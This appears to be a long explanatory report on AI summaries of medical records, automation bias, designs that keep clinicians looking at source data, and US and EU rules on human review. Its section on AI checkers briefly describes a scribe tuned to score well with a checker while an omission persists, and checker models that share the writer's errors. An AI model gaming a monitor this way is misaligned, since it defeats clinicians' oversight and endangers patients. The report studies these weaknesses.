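Other Stanford researchers tested an AI tool that drafts the account of a patient's stay for the discharge summary. Stanford (2026) reports that the drafts were safe and that physicians who used the tool had lower burnout scores. The team's abstract, *MedAgentBrief*, says the main measure was potential harm as judged by the physicians themselves. These physicians had usually just treated the patient, so they had a better chance of noticing omissions than a doctor who uses a summary to learn about a new patient.

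### Old problems presented as new

When Golchini and colleagues first asked GPT-4o for one-liners, it repeatedly presented long-standing conditions as new complaints and results from earlier visits as current ones. The first mistake could lead doctors to order unnecessary tests. The second could be more dangerous, since a normal heart scan from last year might reassure a doctor about today's chest pain.

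The researchers then added three similar cases to each request, along with a physician-written one-liner for every case. Dating errors became much rarer but did not disappear. The paper does not report how many there were before or after the change.

With the examples in place, 21 emergency physicians compared the AI's one-line summaries with those of the treating physicians for 99 visits, without knowing which was which. On five-point scales, they rated the AI's higher for accuracy (4.18 against 3.40), completeness (3.69 against 3.25) and usefulness (3.88 against 3.21). They preferred the AI's version in 50 cases and the physician's in 38, and had no preference in 11.

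The comparison favours the AI because reviewers saw only the old notes that the software had retrieved, while the treating physicians had also examined and talked to the patient. Anything the physicians learned at the bedside could look like a mistake to the reviewers. One reviewer marked down a physician's summary because the patient was "not actually on oxygen", but the old notes could not show whether she was on oxygen that day. Golchini and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest treating the AI's measured advantage as an upper limit.

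### Do clinicians write better summaries?

An AI summary with errors may still be as good as the one a clinician would have written. Shemtob and colleagues had seven British general practitioners invent 70 patient records of ten consultations each. GPT-4 and a doctor who had not written the record each summarised it in about 100 words, and three other doctors rated both versions. The doctors' summaries scored slightly higher on average (7.39 out of 10, against 7.00), but the raters noted 12 inaccuracies in the doctors' summaries and 11 in GPT-4's.

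GPT-4's summaries were less likely than the doctors' to leave out important information, but they included more that was unnecessary. Raters agreed that nothing was superfluous in 92% of their assessments of the doctors' summaries, but in only 41% of their assessments of GPT-4's. A summary of fixed length has to balance omissions against unnecessary detail. GPT-4 took about 16 seconds, while the doctors needed a median of seven minutes just to read the record. The raters correctly guessed who had written a summary about 90% of the time, so their opinions of AI could have influenced their scores.

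*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* found a different result at a Dutch hospital. Across 292 pairs of summaries, the AI's were less complete than the physicians', about as correct, and more concise. Both reviewers trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI's in 85.3%. Perhaps the physicians did better here because discharge summaries usually come from a team that knows the patient, whereas the British doctors were summarising strangers' records. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization* (2025) found that AI-written accounts of hospital stays needed less editing than physicians' but contained more invented information.

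Clinicians' notes are a poor standard for judging AI summaries. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written consultation notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one important discrepancy, and in one collection the average was more than ten. Missing facts were the most common discrepancy. The comparison was strict, since a doctor can have good reasons for leaving something out. Even so, a researcher who scores an AI summary by its resemblance to such notes will sometimes mark it down for correct content.

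### Do links to the source notes help?

Links from a summary to the original notes should make errors easier to find. Verma and colleagues ended each heart-failure summary with references to the source notes, giving the type and date of each note. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients. They had the full record for every patient, and for half of the patients they also had the summary.

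| | Record only | Record and summary |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per patient | 10.30 minutes | 9.45 minutes |
| Questions answered correctly | 88.1% | 86.7% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, and with only eight physicians the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction. Physicians who had the summary used it alone for about 70% of questions, and those who relied on it more finished faster. They may have turned to the record when a question was hard, so this doesn't prove relying on the summary saved time. Seven of the eight still believed the summaries would save them time in practice.

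The test could not reveal every omission. The summaries excluded notes from other hospitals, and the researchers told physicians not to search those notes either, so leaving out an important fact from one of them would not have counted against the summary. The references were also awkward to use because they weren't clickable, and physicians had to scroll down to see them and then find the relevant passage in the note.

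More precise links could solve the second problem. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) points out that citations in AI answers often lead to a whole document, and that readers may take the mere presence of a citation as proof. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) tested a design in which clicking a summary sentence opens the source note and highlights the best-matching sentence. The 46 clinicians and medical students who tried it with invented patient records found it very easy to use. The researchers did not measure whether it helped them catch errors.

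The software highlights the sentence in the note whose meaning seems closest to the one in the summary, and it labels the match "verified" if a similarity score reaches 0.70. But a sentence can score high without supporting the summary. "Moderate aortic stenosis" and "severe aortic stenosis" would probably score high, so a reader would still have to compare the two sentences. If a statement draws on several sentences in the note, the software highlights only one of them.

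Links from a summary to the original notes help only if physicians open them. The best 2026 data on this come from the Norwegian study by Emén and colleagues, who logged every click as 29 physicians reviewed the three long records. The physicians had summaries with these links and spent about 24 minutes on each patient. On average they opened 2.9 links and 8.3 notes per patient, from records of a thousand pages or more. The average number of links opened fell from 5.8 for the first patient to 2.0 for the second and 0.9 for the third.

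Everyone reviewed the patients in the same order, so the decline could reflect tiredness, growing trust in the summaries or differences between the patients. A physician had written most of the summaries, and the session took place outside working hours without interruptions, so in practice clinicians might check an AI's summary more because they trust it less, or less because they are busy. Trials under way may not settle this. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, a randomised trial of Epic's summaries for outpatient clinics, will mainly measure how heavy physicians find their workload, and its listed outcomes do not include how many errors they catch.

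### Can a second AI check the summary?

Since clinicians cannot check everything, some developers have a second LLM compare the text with its source and flag problems. Fox and colleagues tested how well this works for AI scribes, which write notes from recordings of consultations. They made hundreds of pairs of notes, each consisting of an intact note and a copy with a single fact removed, added or altered. Then they had eight versions of an AI checker score each note against the transcript.

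Counting ties as half, the checkers scored the flawed note below the intact one in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Guessing would achieve 50%. In practice a checker has only one version of the note, which makes the task harder. The two checker versions that caught the most omissions flagged about 41% of notes with a missing fact, but also 32% of intact notes.

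Fox and colleagues think the question "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing to look at. Checking improved when they had the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 37% of notes with an omission and 6% of intact ones. If 30 out of 100 notes had an important omission, this method would flag 11 of them, along with about four intact notes. Of the 85 notes that passed, 19 (22%) would still have an omission, compared with 30% before the check.

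The eight basic checkers ran on low-cost settings that did not allow the model to reason, so better-equipped checkers may do better. But checking the summary of a long record is likely to be harder than checking a scribe's note. Most of the few dozen important facts in a consultation belong in the note, whereas a summary should leave out most of the thousands in a record, so the checker also has to judge which ones matter. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same facts without written criteria, the models agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance.

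When a second model finds no fault with the first one's summary, that is weak evidence that the summary is reliable. If both work from the same selection of notes, neither can detect a fact that retrieval left out. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, add that models from different companies can make the same errors. They cite an evaluation of a decision-support system for children's care in which AI checkers agreed with one another more than with physicians. When asked for a pass or fail, the checkers passed at least 89% of the answers that physicians considered unsafe.

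Suppose that 10 of the 100 statements in a set of summaries are wrong, and that checkers accept all the correct ones. A checker that catches nine of the errors accepts 91 statements, one of which is wrong. A checker that tends to make the same mistakes as the writer might catch only two errors and accept 98 statements, eight of which are wrong. The second checker agrees with the writer more often because it is worse at finding errors. Comparing the statements with the patient's record avoids this problem, provided that whoever does it can find the relevant note and read it correctly.

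When errors are rare, even high agreement with clinicians is weak evidence that a checker works, because one that passed every note would usually agree with them. Missed errors can also become more common over time. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of a scribe that leaves out the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns, and a checker that doesn't look for such advice. If developers keep adjusting the scribe to score higher with this checker, the omission may persist or become more common while the scores improve.

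Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians review a random sample of the notes that pass the checker, without knowing its verdict, because it cannot flag errors that it does not recognise. A checker can still save clinicians work if its warnings are specific. One method that Fox and colleagues tested identifies the missing fact and how serious the omission is, so a clinician can look for that fact in the source instead of relying on either model.

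## Which designs keep people looking at the source data?

A clinician who gets a risk score or an AI-written summary can usually act on it without opening anything else. In the Norwegian study by Emén and colleagues, physicians opened fewer links to the original notes with each new patient. Designers can try to prevent this by changing when the AI's answer appears, marking or hiding answers that look doubtful, or putting the patient's data on the same screen.

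Researchers mostly judge these designs by the accuracy of people's final answers. Accuracy can improve just because people copy a good AI more often, so better answers do not show that anyone looked at the source data.

### Should the clinician or the AI go first?

A clinician who has to write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's must read the case without an answer to copy. If she sees the AI's answer first, it may direct her to evidence she would have missed, but she may also stop searching too soon. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Writing down her own diagnosis first may also anchor her, so that she keeps it even when the AI's is better.

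In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of showing AI predictions to 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the predictions together with the X-ray. The other group recorded provisional answers first, then clicked a button to reveal the predictions and could revise their answers.

Radiologists who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and they rarely changed their answer when the AI's was different. Committing first therefore reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. The order made little difference for life-threatening findings, perhaps because radiologists looked hard for those anyway. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who saw its answers from the start did slightly better, though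 its wrong answers offset much of the possible gain.

Both groups took about the same time, which surprised the researchers. The form may partly explain this. Every answer was preset to "no", and only about 7% of possible findings were present, so most provisional answers took no extra clicks.

Earlier experiments had mostly used lay people. In one from 2021, cited by Fogliato and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues found that people followed wrong advice less often when they had to answer first. Such designs are called cognitive forcing because they make people think before they can accept advice. Other versions show the AI's answer only on request, or make people wait while it loads. They improved performance and reduced reliance on the AI, but people took longer over each decision.

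*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians who consulted an LLM before giving their own analysis with physicians who consulted it afterward. The 70 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that had special instructions. The AI listed possible diagnoses and next steps, and could also produce a table of where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis. Twenty-seven physicians read the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using conventional resources such as Google and PubMed, and then pasted the case and their answers into the AI.

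Physicians averaged 85% with the AI first, 82% with the AI second and 75% with conventional resources alone, while the AI alone averaged 87%. These scores are marks for reasoning on a 19-point scale, not the percentage of diagnoses that were correct. The 75% is the AI-second physicians' average before they saw the AI, so part of their rise to 82% could come from considering the case a second time.

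The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. This does not show that they examined the cases more closely. The AI usually did well and the researchers had not planted any errors, so these physicians may simply have scored higher by following it more.

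Physicians who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's output took slightly longer per case (688 seconds compared with 631), but the difference could be due to chance. Six physicians in this group did not follow the instructions on every case. When they were excluded, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant.

The trial also showed that a physician's own answer can influence an LLM's second opinion. Physicians pasted their answers in with the case, and the LLM was instructed to disregard them. Yet in a sample of 58 cases, the LLM's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the prompt contained them, and 3% of the time when it did not. A physician who takes such agreement as confirmation is counting her own opinion twice. Software could avoid this by sending the LLM the case alone and adding the physician's answer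 only afterwards.

Everett and colleagues describe a physician who checked the AI's output against the source data. The AI had written that a patient had a fever, and the physician replied that the case did not mention one. The recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual fever threshold of 100.4 °F. They report this as an example and did not count how often it happened.

A clinician can also have the AI's answer available the whole time she is working out the diagnosis. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, using PULSE, an LLM-based tool that searches the medical literature before giving a diagnosis. They used 82 case reports of uncommon hormonal and related diseases. Five junior specialists diagnosed each case alone and then again after reading PULSE's answer. Three other junior specialists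 and three residents had PULSE's answer from the start.

| | Diagnosed alone first | Had PULSE throughout |
|---|---|---|
| First-choice diagnosis right | 48–56% | 45–62% |
| Correlation between PULSE's answers and the physician's | 0.72–0.88 | 0.29–0.75 |
| Cases where only one of the two was right | 6–15% | 12–37% |

Accuracy was similar, but the physicians who gave their own diagnosis first ended up closer to the AI, the opposite of what happened with the veterinary radiologists. The groups were very small and differed in training, so the habits of a few people could explain this. The tasks also differed, since the radiologists were looking for findings they report every day, whereas the physicians were diagnosing rare diseases. PULSE was right in 57% of cases and the five junior specialists, working alone, in 35%. A physician who has just struggled to diagnose a rare disease has good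 reason to switch when the AI suggests a plausible answer.

Huang and colleagues suggest that having PULSE throughout preserved physicians' independent judgement. It may have, but that independence did not clearly help them. In 4% to 17% of cases, these physicians were right and PULSE was wrong, while in 7% to 24% they were wrong and PULSE was right.

The order also made little difference to final accuracy in the melanoma experiment by Xu and colleagues. The best argument for committing to an answer before seeing the AI's is therefore that it guarantees one look at the case without the AI. A second look would be most useful when the AI disagrees, but none of these experiments recorded whether people took one.

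### Warnings about particular cases

A warning could prompt that second look by marking the answers that most need checking. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested one on 72 physicians with training in AI. The trial followed the team's earlier experiment with wrong LLM advice. Each physician judged six written cases and could open a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

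Half the physicians saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The others also saw its accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each recommendation, a traffic light with a numerical rating, which was the average confidence of three LLMs. The trial's registration, which Lahore University of Management Sciences filed under the same title, lists them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the three had also generated the recommendations. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was higher but below 100%, and green meant it was 100%.

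Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for their diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, the gain on those cases would be about 15 points. But some of it may have come from physicians following correct advice more readily when the traffic light was favourable. The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear which helped.

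The result is encouraging, but it does not show that anyone went back to the patient's data. A physician who sees a red light may reread the case, or she may just drop the advice and go with her first thought. A physician who sees a green light may stop checking altogether. She can improve her score without rereading the case, by trusting the three LLMs instead of the one that wrote the advice. The registered outcomes were all scores for answers, so they would not show whether a physician reread the case or just followed the light.

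The difference matters when the warning is wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and a physician without warnings catches 8 of those errors. With the traffic light, she checks the red cases carefully and barely looks at the others, so she catches 90% of the errors marked red and 10% of the rest.

| Errors marked red | Errors she catches | Errors she follows |
|---|---|---|
| No traffic light | 8 | 12 |
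| 15 of 20 | 14 | 6 |
| 5 of 20 | 6 | 14 |

The better warnings halve the number of errors she follows, but the poorer ones increase it because she has stopped looking at the cases that the light failed to mark. In this example, the light must mark at least 8 of the 20 errors to help her.

The trial may overstate how well such warnings would work in practice. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, and an LLM is probably better at detecting an error that somebody added than one it would make itself. In ordinary use, the errors would be ChatGPT's own. GPT-5.1 might then assign them high confidence, and the other two models might make the same errors. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that this can happen even with models from different companies.

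A specific warning would be more useful than a red light, as with AI checks on written notes. A warning such as "This diagnosis does not fit this morning's potassium result" would direct a physician to one line of the chart.

A simpler approach is to have physicians judge each answer's reliability for themselves. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024) reports a test of this with 20 physicians in Japan. Each physician read 20 medical histories, each with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, and wrote down up to three diagnoses of their own. The AI's list included the correct diagnosis in half of the cases. Ten of the physicians also had to say, for every case, whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on the list.

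The question did not improve diagnosis. Those who had to answer it diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. They judged the list correctly 61.5% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

When physicians correctly judged whether the list contained the right diagnosis, they also diagnosed 54.5% of those cases correctly. The overall figures imply about 21% for the cases where they misjudged the list. Sakamoto and colleagues see this as a sign that better trust calibration could improve diagnosis. But it is hard to judge the list without knowing the right diagnosis, so a physician who recognised the disease would tend to do well at both judging the list and diagnosing the patient.

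The physicians also had very little to check the list against. The histories came from the AI system, which had asked each patient about 20 questions on a tablet and turned the answers into medical language. If the system had failed to ask about an important symptom, the physicians could not ask the patient, and they could not have worked out the answer by reflection.

### Hiding predictions that are likely to mislead

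Software can hide doubtful predictions instead of showing them with a warning, an approach researchers call selective prediction. The clinician then has no AI answer to rely on for that question and must use the chart. Researchers have mostly tested this approach in simulations, which assume that a clinician who gets no prediction decides exactly as she would if there were no AI.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician assessed nine past hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat them for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none. The clinicians assessed the first three patients without AI. For the other six, one group saw the AI's scores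 for all three conditions, while the other saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of scores that were likely to mislead.

When the AI was wrong, clinicians who saw its scores made the right treatment decision 50% of the time, compared with 62% without AI. Hiding the wrong scores recovered part of this loss. But clinicians who saw a message instead of a score were more likely to leave a patient's condition untreated than when they worked without AI. This problem was worst among clinicians who had never used AI in their practice.

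Hiding a score therefore has its own effect. Everyone in that group had ticked a box confirming that the AI might or might not have found the condition likely, but some may still have read a missing score as a low one or concentrated on the conditions that had scores. Jabbour and colleagues point out that failing to treat these patients may harm them more than treating them unnecessarily. Because the patients without AI always came first, tiredness or practice may also have affected the comparison.

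Hospitals could not copy this design exactly, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. They hid every wrong score and a few correct ones, and the correct ones made up about 11% of the hidden scores. A real system would have to guess which scores were wrong, so it would leave some errors on the screen and hide more correct scores.

In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) trained "auditor" models to recognise AI predictions that were likely to be wrong or uncertain, and tested them on emergency department records from two American hospitals. When the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, hiding the predictions that the auditor flagged gave better results than the clinicians' decisions alone.

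The researchers simulated clinicians by taking decisions from the records and changing them by fixed rules. For example, a simulated clinician accepted every AI prediction that an elderly patient was sicker than the clinician had judged, and never accepted a prediction that a patient was less sick. The researchers also assumed that when the software hid a prediction, the original decision stood. The experiment with 259 clinicians contradicts this assumption, so the simulation can show that an auditor picks out predictions worth hiding, but not how clinicians would react. One kind of auditor also used the clinician's decision as an input, so a hospital using it would have to get clinicians to commit to a decision before seeing the prediction.

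### Interfaces built for inspection

Designers can make the data behind the AI's answer easier to examine, instead of controlling when people see the answer. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes AICare, a system that takes this approach to following patients over many visits. It predicts the risk of death within a year for patients on dialysis, and of premature birth for women expecting more than one baby.

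The main screen plots the patient's risk as a curve over time. Pointing at a visit shows the risk and the main laboratory values on that date. A list beside the curve ranks the inputs by how much they influenced the prediction, and clicking one adds its past values to the plot. An LLM writes a short interpretation. A separate view compares the patient's values with those of other patients.

Sixteen clinicians at three Chinese hospital sites each judged five patients using AICare and five using a static summary that showed the same kind of data but no predictions. The researchers counted three actions in the screen recordings, which were usable for 12 of the clinicians.

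| Average count | 9 senior clinicians | 3 junior clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Paging through the list of inputs | 2.04 | 0.93 |
| Pointing at a visit on the curve | 2.13 | 0.60 |
| Moving between past trends and current values | 1.69 | 0.40 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the senior clinicians were challenging the AI, while the juniors used it as a framework for their own analysis. The interviews partly support this. A resident described looking at the risk curve first to judge the patient's overall risk. A chief physician noticed that the written interpretation named a digestive disease as a factor when the record showed that the patient did not have one. She could catch the error because the interpretation and the recorded value were on the same screen.

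The click counts don't show whether the juniors built their analysis on the AI's curve or simply accepted it, since either would involve very few clicks. The juniors spent 75 seconds on each patient with AICare and 111 without it, while the seniors spent 132 with it and 114 without it. Neither change was statistically significant, but a junior who finishes a third faster and looks at few of the details may be relying on the AI too much, a risk the researchers also discuss.

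The accuracy results come from eight clinicians at one hospital, which is too few to settle the matter. The juniors' accuracy fell from 73% to 60% with AICare, while the seniors' rose from 56% to 80%. Only three juniors took part, each judging five patients with AICare and five without, so their fall amounts to two fewer correct judgments. Across all 16 clinicians, confidence rose significantly and the work felt easier, so AICare may have made clinicians more confident without making their answers much better.

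The counts are also an imperfect measure of how much clinicians looked at source data. When a clinician points at the curve, laboratory values and the AI's risk estimate appear together, and the recording cannot show which of them the clinician read. The researchers did not measure how much of the static summary people read, either. The study therefore shows that senior clinicians explored AICare more than juniors did, but it does not show that AICare made either group look at the patient's data more than they would have without it.

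*From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that layout might affect how critically clinicians read an AI's output. In the study, 12 clinicians thought aloud as they worked through written cases. When they used an LLM through ordinary chat, they tended to skim its reply for one detail that confirmed what they already thought, then move on. They were more critical when they saw the AI's reasoning laid out visually and could compare its parts.

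A clinician can find a flaw in the AI's reasoning without checking its facts against the patient's data. The clinicians also engaged more deeply when the LLM played a specialist who needed a formal clinical note. This may have brought them back to the patient's data, because writing such a note means going through the details again, although a clinician would naturally choose the details that support what she already suspects.

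### Which tests measured looking?

AICare's is the only one of these tests that counted how often people inspected patient data, and it did so indirectly.

| Study | How the design is meant to work | Looking at patient data | Main results recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | The clinician reads the X-ray before there is an answer to copy | Not measured | Accuracy, agreement with the AI, time |
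| Everett and colleagues | Clinician and AI each analyse the case, then compare | Not measured | Reasoning score, time, chat transcripts |
| Huang and colleagues | The AI corrects a finished diagnosis or widens the search from the start | Not measured | Accuracy, agreement with the AI |
| Qazi and colleagues | A warning directs attention to doubtful advice | Not measured | Reasoning score |
| Sakamoto and colleagues | A question makes the clinician judge the AI's list | Not measured | Accuracy, judgement of the list |
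| Jabbour and colleagues | The clinician decides without the misleading prediction | Not measured | Diagnosis and treatment decisions |
| Zhu and colleagues | The data behind a prediction are a click away | Counted from screen recordings | Time, accuracy, workload, confidence |

Studies can better measure whether people look at the source data. Han and colleagues tracked the eyes of people who had an evidence card and found that they looked back at the X-ray more often, and Emén and colleagues logged every note that physicians opened. A trial of traffic lights could likewise record whether users returned to the case after a red light and whether they cut their reading short after a green one.

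Written cases also make it unusually easy to look back at the source data, because the whole case often fits on a page or two and the physician has usually just read it. On a ward, she may have to open another program, find the right note among hundreds or walk back to the bedside. A warning that leads people to reread a paragraph in an experiment might not lead them to do any of this during a busy shift.

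The extra time that these designs take adds up over a day. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, committing to an answer before seeing the AI's added between 57 and 92 seconds per case, depending on which physicians one counts. For a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, that would come to between 19 and 31 minutes. If a hospital requires this step without allowing time for it, doctors may type in a hurried guess to get to the AI's answer, without taking the careful look that the design was supposed to guarantee.

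## Does requiring a clinician to check the AI protect patients?

Regulators in the United States and Europe count on clinicians to catch an AI's mistakes. Their rules mostly concern whether a clinician can check the output, which is easier to establish than whether a busy doctor checks it and finds the error.

### What the rules require

Under US law, whether decision support software is regulated as a medical device depends partly on whether a clinician can check its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines, and it must support a health professional. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* says the software must also be meant to let that professional "independently review the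 basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software when deciding about a patient.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its interpretation of these conditions in January 2026. Its current guidance is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that exempt software may now give a single recommendation, whereas the 2022 guidance required more than one. The old requirement may not have protected anyone, because radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues followed wrong advice far more often when it came as a list of five diagnoses.

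The FDA now discusses automation bias under the fourth condition. It says clinicians may be unable to review a recommendation independently when they have to act fast, so software for time-critical decisions can lose the exemption. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still has not defined "time-critical". Cooley objects that the FDA's only cited evidence for automation bias is an aerospace article from 2004. The criticism of the citation is fair, but newer experiments with clinicians support the concern.

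The law firm Frier Levitt says that to meet the fourth condition, developers should state the software's purpose, the patients it is for, the inputs it needs, and how they built and validated it. The list of inputs can help a doctor avoid double counting, but she can't tell from a description of the validation whether a particular recommendation is right for her patient.

The condition also does not require clinicians to check anything, and software that fails it can still be sold as a regulated device. An AI that reads X-rays fails the first condition, however easy its output is to check.

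Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness of the bias may not be enough to prevent it. In the first trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still scored lower when the advice contained errors.

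These duties do not apply yet. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* lists medical devices among these products and gives their original date as August 2027.

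### What would a jury blame?

A doctor may worry more about being sued than about device law. Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied how jurors might react in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026). The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. An AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can make a brain bleed much worse, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

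Participants were more likely to side with the patient if they learned that the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag (106 of 142, or 75%), than if they learned that the radiologist had read it without the AI and then again with it (74 of 140, or 53%).

Both radiologists missed the same bleed after the same warning, so participants were judging how each radiologist had worked. Perhaps someone who has looked twice seems more careful. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI, but that explanation fits badly because the radiologist who read the scan once had rejected the AI's answer.

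The result gives radiologists a reason to record an opinion before they open the AI's. But recording an opinion first can also make people less willing to accept good advice, as with the veterinary radiologists. Bernstein and colleagues presume that double reading would improve accuracy, but their study did not measure this. The legal benefit may not depend on how good the first look was, because a hurried "no bleed" leaves much the same record as a careful one.

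Radiologists also have a reason to go along with any alarm, since more than half of the participants blamed even a radiologist who had read the scan twice. Bernstein told AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, that people tend to think AI is more accurate than it is. This could explain why they blame a radiologist more for missing something when the AI caught it than when no AI was involved. Following a false alarm is probably safer for the doctor than missing a bleed, because an unnecessary scan or biopsy is less likely to end in court.

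In an earlier experiment that Bernstein and colleagues mention, mock jurors who knew the AI's error rate tended to blame radiologists less. If courts heard that figure, doctors might feel freer to override false alarms. But the 282 participants in the newer study only read about one invented case, and did not hear witnesses or debate a verdict as a jury would. AJMC also notes that nobody knows whether reading the scan twice would help a radiologist in court if the AI had missed the bleed too.

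### The case against checking every output

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *The BMJ*, 2026) describes a doctor who examines a thyroid nodule with ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst. An AI flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the AI is right.

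Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that requiring a clinician to check the AI moves responsibility for its safety from its developers to doctors, who already work at the limits of their time and attention. The doctor has to catch errors in a system whose workings she cannot see. They therefore conclude that her review cannot serve as a failsafe. This objection would hold even if clinicians were better than the AI.

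A more radical objection is that clinicians make good AI worse. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, and three co-authors argue this in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026). They claim that generative AI already matches or beats physicians at five mental tasks: gathering information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect AI to be ready to do some of these tasks alone by 2030, and argue that humans who correct its output will then tend to lower its performance.

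A short calculation shows why this can happen. Let p be the share of cases the AI gets right. Let c be the share of its errors that the clinician corrects, and s the share of its right answers that she changes to wrong ones. Checking raises accuracy only if

(1 − p) × c > p × s

As the AI improves, this becomes harder to achieve.

| AI is right in | c must be more than | A clinician who corrects half the errors can spoil at most |
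|---|---|---|
| 80% of cases | 4 times s | 12.5% of right answers |
| 95% of cases | 19 times s | 2.6% of right answers |
| 99% of cases | 99 times s | 0.5% of right answers |

These limits treat all errors as equally harmful. Suppose instead that the errors a clinician corrects would have done ten times as much harm, on average, as the ones she introduces. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, she could wrongly change up to 26% of its right answers before patients were worse off. A clinician who reliably stops fatal doses may therefore protect patients even if she makes the AI less accurate overall. Studies that report only accuracy cannot show whether this happens.

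Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises the evidence that Emanuel and colleagues rely on. A 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, found that combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but adding people made the AI's results worse when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone.

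*AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, a Hindustan Times column by the physician Rajiva Gupta, describes what appears to be the same analysis of 52 studies in more positive terms. Clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians without it. Fewer than half of the clinician-AI teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately, and some did worse.

The two accounts are compatible because they compare the team with different alternatives. A hospital whose doctors work without AI can expect accuracy to improve, on average, if it gives them AI. If the hospital could legally and safely let the AI decide alone, the same studies give little reason to think that adding a doctor would raise accuracy further.

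Emanuel and colleagues blame the teams' poor results partly on algorithm aversion, which about three quarters of studies on the subject have found. They also compare medicine to chess, where computers alone had overtaken even the best human-computer teams by 2017. Chess differs from medicine, though, because a chess program has the whole board as input, while an AI that reads a chart has only what somebody measured, noticed and wrote down.

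### How far ahead is the AI?

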